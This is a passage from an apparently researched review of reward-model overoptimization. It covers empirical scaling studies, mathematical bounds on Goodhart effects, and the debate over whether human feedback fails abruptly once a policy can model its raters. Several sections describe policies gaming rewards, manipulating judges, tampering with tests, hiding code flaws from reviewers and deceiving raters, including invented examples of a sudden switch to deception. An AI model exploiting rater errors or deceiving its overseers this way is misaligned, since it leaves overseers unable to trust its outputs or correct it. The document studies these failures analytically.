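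Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found overoptimization in DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. Using the Reddit summarization data, they tested all 63 combinations of the three algorithms, three policy sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 supplied the gold judgment by comparing each policy's summaries with the ones in the data set.

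With all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, policies often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The researchers report similar trends with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

They then fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), with the win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, and apart from a constant term, this is the 2022 formula for best-of-n. The comparison therefore shows that d is a better axis than KL divergence, but it doesn't establish that the logarithm is right. Both formulas must fail when d is large enough, because they fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

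Policy size mattered much more than it had in 2022. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

This result may not contradict the weak effect of policy size or the worry that more capable policies exploit their rewards more, because in these algorithms a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models withstand more optimization. The experiment can't separate the effect of a better reward model from that of a more capable policy. If the better reward model is the main cause, the results agree with the 2022 paper and provide little evidence about the effect of capability.

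To see what the policies were exploiting, Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the implicit reward. The link was much stronger for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

Another possible cause is that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is at its minimum if the policy gives A and B half the probability each, but also if it gives all the probability to C, which nobody has rated. In a toy task with a single comparison, all three algorithms shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

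The usual training statistics did not help either. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the win rate, so a developer tracking that accuracy would have missed the decline, however gradual it was.

Using GPT-4 as the judge has one advantage over the 2022 design. Because people supplied the summarization comparisons and GPT-4 judged the outputs, a mistake that people made consistently could in principle show up as a loss. However, the experiment does not separate such mistakes from other errors, and GPT-4 has its own biases.

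### Ensembles of reward models

If a policy exploits the mistakes of one reward model, an obvious remedy is to use an ensemble of several. Each model is trained separately on human preferences, and the policy loses reward where the models disagree, so it no longer benefits from an answer that only one of them scores too highly.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reused the synthetic setup from Gao and colleagues, which makes their study about as direct a test of the 2022 findings as there is. They also found overoptimization with a single reward model, and ensembles reduced it. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues stated in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

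Disagreement in an ensemble exposes an error only if the members do not share it, and models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Bai and colleagues saw the same weakness when they used a second reward model as a judge. Mistakes by the raters are the extreme case. If every member learns from the same mistaken comparisons, they can all make the same error, and the penalty for disagreement will be small where it is needed.

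### Repeated rounds of feedback

Gao and colleagues only calculated how much fresh feedback should help, but Bai and colleagues had already tried collecting it from people. About once a week, they gave crowdworkers their latest policies to talk to, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They wanted data on very good answers, which earlier policies had rarely produced.

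To check that the benefit did not simply come from having more data, they compared two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons with otherwise identical settings. The first policy's data came only from the original collection, while the second's came in equal parts from the original collection, best-of-n samples and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

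The final reward model was less accurate on the new comparisons, choosing correctly on 70% of those from best-of-n samples and 67% of those from the weekly rounds, compared with 74% of the original test comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar drop. Their larger reward model agreed with labelers 70% of the time on summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy before reinforcement learning, and 62% of the time afterwards. But agreement among the labelers also fell, from 71% to about 60%. A drop in a reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a policy has learned to exploit it, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

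In simulated experiments, Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimization. Bai and colleagues had done roughly this, training new policies each time rather than continuing with the old ones.

Both studies support the prediction that fresh feedback helps, but neither shows what happens when the policy can mislead the people who provide the feedback. New comparisons correct a reward model only where the raters are right, and each round reinforces any mistakes they make.

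### How few studies vary the policy

Only some of these studies strictly repeat the 2022 experiment. Coste, Wolf and their colleagues used a gold model and kept the basic design. Aouad and colleagues did the same, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion. Rafailov and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the judge. The studies differ mainly in the reward model, the data or the training method, and few compare policies of different sizes.

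| Study | Gold judgment | Policy sizes compared | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Larger reward model | 1.2 and 6 billion | Fixed at 12 million, then at 3 billion |
| Bai and colleagues | Second reward model | Seven, from 13 million to 52 billion | Fixed at 52 billion, or the same size as the policy |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | The policy itself |
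| Raychev and colleagues | Separate gold scores | Four, from 0.6 to 8 billion | Size varied separately |

Bai and colleagues covered by far the widest range of policy sizes, with the largest 4,000 times the size of the smallest. When all the policies trained against the same reward model, larger policies started with higher reward, but the lines of reward against d were roughly parallel. This fits the weak effect of policy size found in 2022.

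This is limited evidence about the threshold claim, because the parallel lines describe the climb and the claim concerns the failure. No policy was larger than the reward model it trained against, so the experiment did not test a strong policy against a weak judge. Some of the smaller policies were also unstable, probably because 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the comparison data and the small models' answers were unlike those the reward model had been trained on.

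Raychev and colleagues' design suits the question better, because they changed policy size and reward-model size in separate experiments and scored both against the same gold standard. However, their plots against KL divergence are a weak test of the 2022 formulas. They could not fully reconstruct how the KL values had been processed, and some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. They warn against reading the reward-model plots as a fitted law.

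Larger policies tend to do better under ordinary amounts of optimization. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer of Stiennon and colleagues to the 1.3-billion-parameter one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) openly reproduced this benefit of scale with Pythia models, and its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer. But a policy can improve with size at one level of optimization and still fail differently when optimized further.

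Studies of other safety problems also cover few model sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed how various safety problems change with scale and found that most comparisons used two to five sizes. Canale then measured Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in a preregistered analysis. For each problem, he used a power law, aN^α, to estimate how the effort needed to correct it grows with model size N. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does.

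The estimate was −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky stated dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Canale's rules classed the sycophancy result, the least conclusive of the three, as undetermined. Sycophancy is also the most relevant of the three faults, since it is one way to win undeserved approval. These experiments measured how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a fault. They did not optimize policies more strongly against a learned reward, so they neither repeat the 2022 curves nor test the threshold claim.

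Canale also proves a result that shows how extrapolation can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total effort is the sum of two power laws, 100N^0.5 + N^1.5, where N is measured in units of the smallest model. At N = 1 the first term dominates, and the total grows with an exponent of about 0.51. At N = 100 the terms are equal and the exponent is 1. At N = 10,000 it is about 1.49. Someone who fitted a single power law to the small models would badly underestimate the trend for large ones. A problem can therefore get much worse with scale than early measurements suggest, even if the curve has no threshold or jump.

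In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that policies move up through four levels of exploitation as they become more capable. The levels, from lowest to highest, are exaggerating superficial features such as length, taking shortcuts that produce a convincing answer without the work behind it, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the surrounding tests and tools.

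The garbled summaries and the reliance on length both belong to the lowest level, and neither requires the policy to model the rater. Modelling the rater would belong to the third level. If Wang and colleagues are right about the progression, repeating the 2022 experiment with similar models will keep producing similar curves, whatever happens at the higher levels.

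## Mathematical models of smooth decline and collapse

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trial and error, so the good fit does not explain why gold reward falls or show whether it could fall much faster under other conditions. Other researchers have proved that strongly optimizing an imperfect proxy can produce a gentle curve in some models and a severe loss in others, depending largely on the assumptions made about the proxy's errors.

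### The square-root bound

Even with a perfect reward model, gold reward can rise only so far within a given KL divergence. Suppose that gold rewards under the starting policy π₀ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the optimized policy π has moved at most K nats. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from a general inequality, which holds for any function f of the answer:

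(average of f under π) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of exp(f) under π₀).

The right side minus the left side is the KL divergence between π and a version of π₀ reweighted by exp(f), and a KL divergence is never negative. Now let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2), so dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

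This is true for every t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

At 6 nats the gain is at most 3.5 standard deviations, and at 10 nats it is at most 4.5. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. With a perfect reward model, the best of 1,000 normal draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

Because d = √K, this upper bound is linear in d. It applies at any distance, whereas Bai and colleagues' argument for a straight line covered only small changes to the policy.

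Reversing the sign of R gives the same limit on losses. At 0.01 nats, average gold reward cannot move by more than 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, so a policy cannot collapse while it stays very close to its starting point. If gold rewards are normal, the limit also means that the 2022 formulas must eventually fail, because both end up falling faster than any straight line. With the earlier invented best-of-n coefficients (α = 0.6, β = 0.15), the formula crosses the limit at about 180 nats, far beyond any best-of-n experiment.

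However, this protection depends on the distribution being normal. A terrible answer that the starting policy gives once in a million times may hardly affect σ, but the bound no longer limits the damage the answer can do. When Aouad and colleagues looked at gold scores for four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

### The limit set by comparison data

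Training data also limits how much a policy can gain. Aouad and colleagues model a large pool of answers with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant, and the reward model learns from M pairwise comparisons of answers.

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest. Since the best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean on average, the data sets a second ceiling:

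gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

For large budgets, a policy's gain can come within a factor of √2 of this limit. If the developers compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, they obtain a complete ranking, and the policy can pick the best relevant answer that its KL budget allows. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

The ceiling rises slowly with data. If p = 1, it is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget for optimization should grow with log(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

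To test the prediction about data, the researchers used their 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws (8.0 nats) on 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n and fitted a + b√(log M) to ten of these peaks.

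For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all proxy sizes, it explained between 97.0% and 99.2% with consistent labels, and between 94.7% and 96.3% with random labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking. Reweighting the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy reward, an idealized form of reinforcement learning, gave similar results.

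The fits are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were random. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, though statistical tests did favour the square root for the larger proxies with consistent labels. The fitted curve leaves out p and adds a free constant, so fitting it tests the general shape of the law, not the exact bound.

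In Aouad and colleagues' theory, gold reward flattens as the KL budget grows but never falls. The proxy assigns each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, and a larger budget cannot lower either. They warn that too large a budget risks overoptimization, but their model contains no such loss. Their experiment also doesn't settle whether gold reward declines gradually or abruptly, because the fits use only the peak of each curve. They plot whole curves for four amounts of data but don't fit or describe what happens after the peak.

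### Independent noise

A learned proxy has errors that the ideal proxy lacks. In the simplest case, regressional Goodhart, the error is independent normal noise, and the slope of gold reward against proxy reward is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are 1 and 0.5, the slope is 2/3. The best of 1,000 draws gains about 4.0 points of proxy reward and 2.6 points of gold reward. More draws widen the gap, but gold reward rises steadily along with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits. They conclude that the decline in their experiment must come from noise with some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart's law.

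A different noise distribution can explain only part of a decline. If the noise is independent of quality, best-of-n cannot push average gold reward below its starting value. Raising an answer's gold reward without changing its noise cannot lower its rank, so better answers are at least as likely to be selected. If average gold reward does fall below its starting value, the noise must depend on quality in some way.

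### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise can still eliminate the whole gain if it is occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

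For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises average proxy reward by more than 10 points. Its KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats.

If the chance of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With heavy tails, a policy can have a huge score and a tiny KL divergence while 99.9% of its answers are no better than before.

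Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimizer that accepts any answer with a proxy reward above some threshold. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, average gold reward grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that gold reward itself has no upper limit. If the errors are independent and have much heavier tails than gold reward, the average eventually returns to its starting value, because almost every answer accepted at very high thresholds scores well due to an unusually large error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy ends up no worse than it began.

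The theorem about KL divergence shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers think ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence. They are more worried about a cap on KL divergence, because once a policy gets most of its reward from rare, extreme errors, it can make those errors more extreme by giving up quality elsewhere.

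Tests on two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Proxy rewards for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, though one reward model's results on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the original model by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text and could have missed higher-scoring sequences, but heavy tails do not seem to be the usual reason for overoptimization.

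### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues think the decline in the 2022 experiment occurred because the reward model's errors were not independent of answer quality. As a policy learns to exploit those errors, its answers may also gain features that make them worse.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows when such dependence makes gold reward fall. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(s × proxy reward), where s, one over the penalty strength, measures optimization pressure. Differentiating the average gold reward gives

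rate of change with s = covariance of gold and proxy reward among the policy's current answers.

Gold reward therefore rises as long as answers that the reward model scores higher also tend to have higher gold reward. It peaks when the covariance between the two scores reaches zero and falls once the covariance is negative. This decline fits the anti-correlation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their overoptimized summarizer.

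If the number of possible answers is finite, ideal reweighting, like best-of-n, produces a smooth curve for any reward model. Even if disastrous answers begin at a sharp cutoff in proxy reward, the average still changes smoothly with s, though perhaps very steeply. Real training can be less smooth because it doesn't follow the ideal path exactly.

Selecting for a higher proxy reward can lower the mean gold reward even when the proxy's errors are unbiased and light-tailed, if their variance depends on the gold reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold rewards are normal with variance 1. The proxy reward equals the gold reward when the gold reward is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre answers in between, the proxy adds a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. Almost all the very high proxy rewards therefore belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Answers with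 a proxy reward above 1 have a mean gold reward of 0.74, while those above 3 have a mean of only 0.34.

At still higher thresholds, the average slowly recovers toward 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among answers that pass because of favorable errors, the better ones need slightly smaller errors.) With either limit, gold reward stops growing, whereas it would grow without bound if the errors were independent. Errors can therefore produce a rise followed by a smooth fall even without heavy tails or a policy that models its rater.

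### Proxies that leave something out

Dependence also arises when a proxy ignores something people care about and the optimizer has limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a world with several valuable attributes, where increasing one eventually means reducing another. The proxy covers only some of these attributes.

The main example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The numbers in this table are invented to fit the model, with the two attributes in the proxy kept equal to each other, the two outside it also kept equal to each other, and no attribute allowed to drop below zero.

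| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls without a jump, but the fall gets much steeper near the end. Raising the proxy from 10 to 14 lowers utility by 4 points, and raising it by another 0.14 lowers utility by almost 2 more. Near the limit, the system gives up the last of the neglected attributes for very small gains in the proxy. A developer who extrapolated from the gentle part of the curve would underestimate the final loss.

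Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough. The result holds for every incomplete proxy in their model, whatever optimization method the system uses.

They also show how people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy. At any moment, a given amount of resources yields the most utility when spent on certain attributes. If the proxy covers these attributes and the system wastes nothing, small increases in the proxy also increase utility. People can then choose new attributes and repeat the process. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time, and does not interfere with the revisions.

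A proxy reward can omit part of the true objective without causing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms never ranks a worse plan above a better one. But a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is the better plan.

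Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise proxy reward and lower true reward. They prove that when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two different non-constant linear rankings of a continuous range of policies must put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result still holds when only policies close to optimal under the proxy are considered, but exceptions always exist for a finite set of policies.

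This is a strong result about whether harm is possible, but it doesn't predict how large or sudden the harm will be. A proxy counts as hackable even if the worst possible disagreement is trivial and no training run ever reaches it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Catastrophe and capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume a much stronger optimizer and derive a much worse outcome. Their agent fully understands its environment and picks the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them.

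They argue that such an agent is dangerous because it is competent. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, probably with disastrous results. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the average values of these two behaviours.

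Their main theorem gives the minimum information about human preferences that a proxy needs to keep average performance above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / a.

Here *D* measures how far the safety threshold is from the value of pursuing an arbitrary reward. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and *a* is the highest of these probabilities. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, the proxy has to identify a long list of safe alternatives, and the list grows as *a* shrinks.

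To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the value of pursuing an arbitrary reward, including a margin for its variance, is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the proxy needs 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons, whereas Aouad and colleagues' largest data set had 300,000.

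The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other, whereas developers train reward models to generalize from limited examples. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups, with perfect generalization within each group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement remains enormous if similar outcomes are about equally hard to bring about. They leave other forms of generalization to future work, and the main uncertainty is whether real preferences have enough structure to avoid this result.

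They also prove that limited optimization can be useful. Given any positive amount of information, some proxy optimized at some level of pressure beats the best policy chosen without information, as long as some uninformed policies would turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The result resembles the rise in the 2022 curves, but the theorem does not describe the path from that level of pressure to catastrophe. The model also does not separate the two axes on which failure can be gradual. A single number controls how closely the agent stays to the uninformed policies, and the researchers treat it as both optimization pressure and a limit on capability.

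One recent paper, Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), does place a threshold on capability. Wang and Huang model an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its developers evaluate. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated aspects, so the result is worse than the best possible division would give, though the agent may still improve on its starting point.

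They also prove that, if many pairs of tools interact, evaluation covers a shrinking share of the aspects of quality as an agent gains tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect, 10 tools produce 55 aspects and 100 tools produce 5,050. Coverage then tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

The capability threshold is a conjecture. Wang and Huang suggest that a weak agent spends all its effort on the task, because even a little more effort there is very valuable. As its resources grow, extra effort on the task brings less benefit, and at some point the agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate. This argument makes a threshold plausible, but a full proof would need to show that the net benefit of this manipulation keeps rising with capability, which they have not shown in general.

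Even if the threshold exists, results may not fall suddenly when capability crosses it, because the agent could begin with a tiny amount of manipulation and increase it gradually. Wang and Huang's second conjecture, that results may get worse as capability passes the threshold, assumes that the transition is "sufficiently sharp". Their model therefore does not show that human feedback fails abruptly.

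### A cliff beyond the tested range

None of these models rules out a sudden drop in answer quality that an experiment is too small to reach. In the earlier example, quality dropped suddenly at the top thousandth of answers, and best-of-n averaged this into a gradual decline. If the drop affects a smaller fraction of answers, the decline happens at larger n. In another example invented for this report, the top fraction e of answers by proxy reward are disastrous and the rest are fine. Best-of-n then avoids disaster with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

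| n | KL (nats) | Chance of avoiding disaster, e = 0.0001 | Chance of avoiding disaster, e = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 37% | 99% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.2% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0% | 37% |

When one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, the decline occurs between about 6 and 10 nats. When one in a million is disastrous, most of the decline occurs beyond 60,000 draws, the most that the 2022 experiment used. At that rate, a test on 100 prompts with 1,000 draws each would have only about a 10% chance of selecting even one disastrous answer. The resulting curve could fit a simple formula very well yet contain almost no information about the collapse.

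Reinforcement learning could cause the same collapse at an ordinary KL divergence. A policy that gave only these one-in-a-million answers would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, less than the 14 and 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers. A policy that gave them 1% of the time would have a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If these answers are bad enough, even a 1% rate can outweigh all the gains from the other answers.

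The fraction e also depends on the policy and the reward model. If a more capable policy were better at producing answers that fool its rater, e could be larger from the start. An increase in e from one in a million to one in 10,000 would raise the chance of disaster at n = 10,000 from 1% to 63%, with no change in optimization pressure.

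## The argument for a threshold and whether smooth curves bear on it

The threshold claim is that human feedback fails abruptly once a policy can model its raters effectively. The argument for it draws on several writers, none of whom sets out the whole argument and some of whom reject parts of it.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument for a threshold starts from item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky argues that the best predictor of people's ratings will also predict the raters' errors. He writes that a system that learned to predict the ratings perfectly and maximized them perfectly would kill the people who gave them. He calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimizer, so a better training algorithm would not help.

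Yudkowsky doesn't claim in this item that training would produce a system that maximizes ratings. Elsewhere in the list, he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not make a system pursue that objective in new circumstances. Natural selection optimized humans to pass on their genes, for example, but people do not explicitly pursue that goal.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, alignment researcher John Wentworth tells Eli Tyre why he expects training to produce a system that pursues ratings. He thinks a capable AI will form a roughly human concept of happiness and also a concept of the process that produces its ratings. When happiness and ratings conflict during training, the ratings determine the reward, so training favours a system that pursues ratings. After deployment, the system could pursue them in ways that were unavailable before. If its concept refers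 to the physical raters, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. If its concept refers to the software that stores the ratings, it might fill the database with thumbs-ups.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, raises a similar worry about the human simulator, a system that reports what a person would believe. If people sometimes mark false answers as correct, the simulator fits their labels better than a system that reports what it knows. In 2022, Cotra argued that a capable model would likewise do whatever earns reward. In Zack Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimistic character argues that each mistaken thumbs-up from a rater pushes training toward a system that models the training process instead of adopting the goals its developers intended.

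One commenter on Davis's dialogue describes a system that writes code and loses reward for every vulnerability human reviewers find. At some point the system can recognize flaws that the reviewers miss. From then on, code with flaws that only the system can see earns the same reward as secure code. This illustrates a possible threshold, but the system would still need some reason to prefer the flawed code, such as a better score for speed.

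### The premises

Together, these ideas give an argument with five premises.

1. Rater errors are predictable. A card example from the same discussion, slightly simplified, shows why this matters. Every card in a deck should show 0, but a third of them show 1. If the wrong cards are in random places, the best guess for each card is still 0. If every third card is wrong, a good predictor learns to say 1 on every third card.
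2. A capable policy can represent those errors. It can predict what a rater will approve of separately from what is true or good.
3. Training rewards the policy for using that representation.
4. The answers it finds this way are very bad. Everyday rating errors are often mild. Wentworth gives the example of a theme park where queuing takes up 95% of his time but only about 30% of his memories. A rating based on memory would be too high, but the visit wouldn't be a disaster. The argument needs much larger gaps between rating and quality.
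5. Overseers cannot see that the answers are bad, so they do not correct the ratings.

If the first four premises are true, human feedback eventually fails, and the fifth explains why nobody fixes it. None of the five determines how quickly quality falls as capability grows. The ability to represent rater errors could improve a little with each larger model, and training could reward using that ability a little more each time.

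In his conversation with Wentworth, Tyre mainly doubts the third premise. He suggests that early in training, an AI has no clear model of the rating process. It learns simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and some of these might survive. But he sees a difficulty with this. A safe AI has to generalize from "stabbing people is very bad" and "shooting people is very bad" to a broader rule against violating people's bodies, without generalizing further to a model of the rating process that produced these judgments.

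Wentworth replies that an AI is general roughly to the extent that it plans with concepts instead of relying on fixed urges, so he expects fewer of the early lessons to survive than in humans. He calls this a very rough claim. Tyre points out that GPT-4 is fairly general and guesses that it works more like a set of overlapping heuristics. They agree that omniscient raters would remove the pressure to favour ratings over happy humans. Wentworth adds that training would then not determine which of the two the AI ended up wanting, because they would never differ.

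### What could make the failure abrupt

The argument also needs the premise that, over some small range of capability, the policy starts to exploit its raters much more. The neighbouring items in Yudkowsky's list, on problems that stay hidden until a system is highly capable, support something like this. He argues that a more intelligent system has new options, and that even problems developers fixed early may return. He gives deliberate deception of overseers as an example and guesses that it is about average in how early it appears, which would mean that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear later.

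He argues from human history that many problems will appear together after a sharp gain in capability. By the standards of natural selection, contraception and other technologies that broke the link between human behaviour and reproduction arrived late and close together. This supports the idea that failure will be sudden in time. If developers go from a weak model to a much stronger one in a single step, results can change suddenly even if they would have changed smoothly across the models in between.

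A policy can also change strategy suddenly while its abilities grow smoothly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a policy can give an honest answer or a deceptive one. The honest answer has a true quality of 0.8 and earns a rating of 0.8. The deceptive answer has a true quality of 0.1. It earns a rating of 1 if it fools the rater and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of fooling the rater, p, rises steadily with capability. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ gives the deceptive one with probability

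σ((p − 0.8)/λ).

| p | True quality, strong penalty (λ = 0.2) | True quality, weak penalty (λ = 0.01) | Average rating, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Quality declines gently as the policy becomes more capable under the strong penalty, but under the weak penalty it collapses between p = 0.75 and p = 0.85, while the average rating goes up. Failure can therefore be gradual with capability under light optimization and abrupt under heavy optimization. This example has only one prompt, however. If honest answers to different prompts earn different ratings, the policy switches at a different value of p for each prompt, and average quality over prompts falls more gradually.

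Gradual failure can also look abrupt. Wentworth argues this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), comparing RLHF to a software executive who pays staff to get rid of error messages. Staff fix some problems, but the rest become harder to see, so nobody works on them. Quality could then decline steadily for years without affecting the ratings, until a consequence became too large to miss. This version of the argument assumes that overseers can't see the decline, but it doesn't require a sudden drop in quality.

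Wentworth's view of how exploitation develops counts against a sharp threshold. In the comments on Davis's dialogue, he writes that models can "incrementally learn to predict the systematic errors in human ratings" before they have a full model of the rater. His example is the robotic hand that moved between the viewer and the object. He adds that people who work with RLHF have told him that models exploit rater mistakes more as they get larger.

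The robotic hand supports only part of this. It shows that a policy can exploit a rater's error without modelling the rater, since training reinforced whatever looked good, but not that the policy predicted anything. The remark about larger models is an anecdote, and Davis asked for details. But if Wentworth is right, exploitation grows with capability, and anyone claiming a threshold has to explain why its effects would suddenly get worse. The switch in the table is one possible explanation.

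### The exchange between Davis and Wentworth

Davis's dialogue is between Doomimir, who expects AI to kill everyone, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful. The debate continued in the comments, where Davis wrote as Simplicia and Wentworth as Doomimir. Wentworth did not endorse everything he wrote in that role.

Davis started from a distinction that Christiano drew in 2015 between a system that labels a video by predicting what a person would call it and one that recognizes what is in the video, much as a person does. If the video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the system that predicts people's labels might label it an apple. Davis thought that current language models mostly work like the system that recognizes things. He considered what training produces to be a complicated empirical question that arguments about perfect optimization could not settle.

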